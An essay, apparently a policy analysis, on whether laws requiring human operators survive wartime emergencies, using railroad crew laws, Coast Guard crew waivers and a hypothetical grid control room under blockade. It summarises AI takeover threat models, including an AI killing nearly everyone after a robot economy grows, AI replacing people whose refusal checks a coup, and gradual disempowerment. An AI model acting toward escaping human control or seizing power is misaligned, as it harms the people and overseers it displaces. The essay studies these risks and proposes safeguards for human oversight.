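The federal government took over the railroads that December. The Federal Control Act of March 1918 preserved the states' "lawful police regulations" in a provision that the U.S. Supreme Court considered in a 1919 case about freight rates. Full-crew laws were such regulations because states justified them as safety measures. But the Act exempted state rules that affected the transport of troops, war materials or government supplies from this protection. A federal official could therefore have argued that a crew law did not apply to a munitions train.

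A newspaper report, a business group's study and a clause in a statute do not establish how many trains ran with full crews in 1918 or how often officials used the exception. The best evidence that such a rule can last comes from Arkansas, whose crew laws of 1907 and 1913 were still in force after both world wars. The Supreme Court upheld them again in 1968.

During the Second World War, federal regulators suspended limits on train length, and those limits were never fully restored. In June 1945, the Supreme Court struck down Arizona's limit for interstate trains, in a case about trains run before the suspension. The Court said full-crew laws, which it had upheld in the past, were different because they added to railroads' costs without seriously obstructing traffic. This contrast supports the idea that a crew rule is most likely to survive when it raises wage costs without reducing capacity,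 though two kinds of railroad law are a very small sample.

### Merchant ships short of officers

American merchant ships were a harder test of minimum-crew rules, because there were too few experienced people. A ship needed a waiver to sail with fewer people in any class than its inspection certificate required, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Coast Guard At War, Volume XIII* (1944). In the year to June 1943, inspectors examined 1,556 new vessels under construction, three times as many as the year before. The armed forces and other industries were competing for the same experienced people.

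In April 1943, the Coast Guard gave masters of cargo ships and tankers a standing waiver. The version reprinted in its *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council* (1946) let a master replace a required officer with one of lower rank, or a rated seaman with one of lower rating, if the ship would otherwise have been delayed. He had to make every reasonable effort to find someone with the required rank or rating, choose the best substitute available and judge the crew sufficient for the voyage. He also had to report each substitution and certify that, as far as he knew, nobody with an interest in the ship had caused the shortage.

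The waiver allowed less skilled crews but not smaller ones. A ship that was short of people when a voyage began had to apply for an individual waiver through a separate procedure, and the application form left much to the applicant's judgment. On January 7, 1946, four months after Japan's surrender, a ship's agent applied for a waiver for one coastal voyage from San Francisco to Los Angeles. In the papers for this U.S. Coast Guard *Waiver Order* (1946), he stated that the waiver would not impair safety and was necessary in the conduct of the war.

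By then, officials were defining the war very broadly. An amendment that month defined "conduct of the war" to include the country's readjustment to peace. The Coast Guard treated every American-registered merchant ship as eligible until June 30, 1946, unless shipping officials excluded it. It also canceled a May expiry date for wartime rules on able seamen, leaving them in force indefinitely.

Congress put a time limit on the waiver power. In its *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council* (1945), the Coast Guard warned that the power would expire on December 31, 1945, and that many ships could not comply with the ordinary rules by then. Congress allowed more time. By September 1946, the Coast Guard was planning to withdraw waivers gradually before a new deadline of March 31, 1947.

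Some standards recovered earlier. From January 1945, the U.S. Coast Guard (1945) required chief mates to serve a year, instead of six months, before becoming masters of ocean ships. The waiver power became a lasting part of American law. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Waivers of Navigation and Vessel Inspection Laws and Regulations* cites a law of December 1950 under which the Defense Department could seek waivers for national defense.

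When qualified officers were scarce, the Coast Guard generally filled the post with someone less qualified. This is weak evidence that a human-operation rule would survive a crisis. But the ships could not have sailed without a crew, so the case does not show what the Coast Guard would have done if a machine could have stood the watch.

### Rivalry, emergency powers and AI

Some writers on AI think rivalry between countries would remove people much faster than these precedents suggest. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. In the darker one, the United States and China each fear falling behind the other, so they create special economic zones where AI systems can build factories and robots without the usual regulations. By 2030 the robot economy can run without people, and the AI kills nearly everyone.

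A zone would get around a human-operation rule without anyone suspending it. Existing control rooms could keep their crews while companies built uncrewed power stations and ports in the zone. The rule would stay in force but cover a shrinking share of the economy. To prevent this, a law would have to apply to new chokepoints wherever companies built them.

*AI 2027* is a story, so it is not evidence that governments would create such zones. The first factories in a zone would need electricity, materials and machine parts from outside. People at the chokepoints in those supply chains would keep some leverage for a while, if the law let them refuse.

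Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, governments have less reason to serve them, and competition penalizes countries that keep people in jobs machines do better. If they are right, a human-operation rule would have to survive continual pressure as well as occasional emergencies.

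*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) focuses more on individual leaders. It points out that anyone seizing power has needed many other people to cooperate, and that AI able to replace soldiers and officials could remove this check. A declared emergency would give a leader seeking power a respectable reason to replace people who might refuse to cooperate.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI for much longer. They argue that poorly controlled systems are often bad for business, and that races to cut corners on safety vary by industry and can be regulated. They cite self-driving cars, where companies with stronger safety records have tended to do better.

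Their argument is strongest in peacetime, when customers can leave and accident victims can sue. Emergency orders can protect companies from some of those lawsuits, and a government that fears defeat may accept a risk of accidents that it would otherwise reject.

### A grid control room under blockade

Suppose a hostile navy blockades an island country that imports all its fuel. The country has enough fuel for 60 days of normal electricity generation. One control room runs the grid, and the law requires six licensed operators there at all times. If each operator works an average of 54 hours a week, that takes 19 people. The army has called up six of them and two more are ill, which leaves 11.

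The 11 operators cannot solve the problem by working longer hours, because six posts require 1,008 hours of work a week, or almost 92 hours each. If the army released three operators, the 14 could fill every post by working 72 hours each, which is tiring but possible for some weeks. This is the least disruptive remedy, and a government that thought clearly would try it before considering suspending the rule.

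Suppose that an AI system has advised the control room for two years and could send the commands itself. Engineers estimate that it would cut fuel use by 3 percent if it acted alone, and by 2 percent if operators had to approve its main decisions. The fuel would last 61.9 days without operator approval and 61.2 days with it, so keeping human control would mean about 15 fewer hours of electricity.

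The government would have to weigh the 15 hours of electricity lost to human approval against the risk of sabotage. If a successful attack on the AI would cause a blackout five days longer without the operators, keeping them would be worthwhile as long as the chance of such an attack exceeded about 13 percent. This comparison is crude, because a sudden blackout does more harm than a planned shortage. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. If human approval meant losing six days of electricity instead of 15 hours, keeping the operators would not be worthwhile even if the attack were certain.

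Saving fuel might not be the government's only motive for suspending the rule. As supplies ran low, someone would have to decide which districts lost power. Suppose the government ordered the control room to cut off a city whose leaders wanted to negotiate with the enemy, and the operators refused. The rule would be working as its supporters intended, and the government would have a much stronger reason to suspend it. It could still cite fuel savings as the official reason. A rule that a minister could waive whenever he found it necessary would offer no protection here.

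### Writing the emergency clause

Legislators could reduce these risks when they write the rule. Five designs address different parts of the problem.

| Design | What happens in a crisis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Relax hours before headcount | Remaining operators work longer before any post becomes empty | Fatigue, and a limit on how many absences it can cover |
| Shutdown as the default | The site stops if it cannot provide a crew | Unusable where stopping causes the disaster |
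| Short sunset | A waiver ends within days or weeks unless someone renews it | Officials may keep renewing it |
| Outside approval | Someone other than the official who wants the waiver must agree | Delay, or an approver who always agrees |
| Equipment that needs a person | Certain actions are physically impossible without an operator on site | The site fails if nobody can get there |

Relaxing limits on working hours is the easiest first step to justify, since it keeps people in control and helps with most short absences. Licensed operators should also be exempt from military call-up, because longer hours could not make up for losing half of them.

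Making shutdown the default gives the owner a strong incentive to keep enough operators, because an empty post stops the owner's income. This default suits a reactor or chemical plant that others can do without for a while. For a grid control room, a better default would be a limited mode in which automatic protection keeps working but the AI may not make major changes, such as disconnecting a city.

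A sunset needs a limit on total time as well as on each waiver. For example, a site could operate below its minimum crew for three days on its own authority, then for up to three 14-day periods with outside approval, for a total of 45 days in a year. After that, the legislature would have to vote on any extension. The limit might be too short for a long war, but the government would have to make its case in public instead of extending the waiver quietly.

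Outside approval would matter most when the government itself wanted the operators gone. The approving panel could include a judge, an engineer and someone the operators chose. If the panel did not answer in time, the waiver should end, since it would otherwise continue without approval whenever the panel could not meet. The wartime ship waiver suggests that an owner should also have to certify that it did not cause the shortage, so that a company could not dismiss its operators and then claim an emergency because they were gone.

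A government could suspend any of these designs by signing an order, except equipment that needs a person to operate it. Many trains have a device that applies the brakes if the driver stops responding. A grid could similarly require an operator to turn a key on site before anyone disconnected a large district or restarted the system after a blackout. Engineers could bypass the key, but that would take time and require people willing to do it. Several people in different places should be able to use such a key.

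The key would be a formality unless the operator also had readings from instruments the AI does not control, enough time to check them, and legal protection for refusing.

Finally, a waiver that lets an owner operate without a crew should not let the owner remove the manual controls. The law could require the owner to keep the manual equipment working, pay the absent operators to train, and have them run a shift by hand every month. A crew could then return if the machines failed or the legislature refused to extend the waiver.
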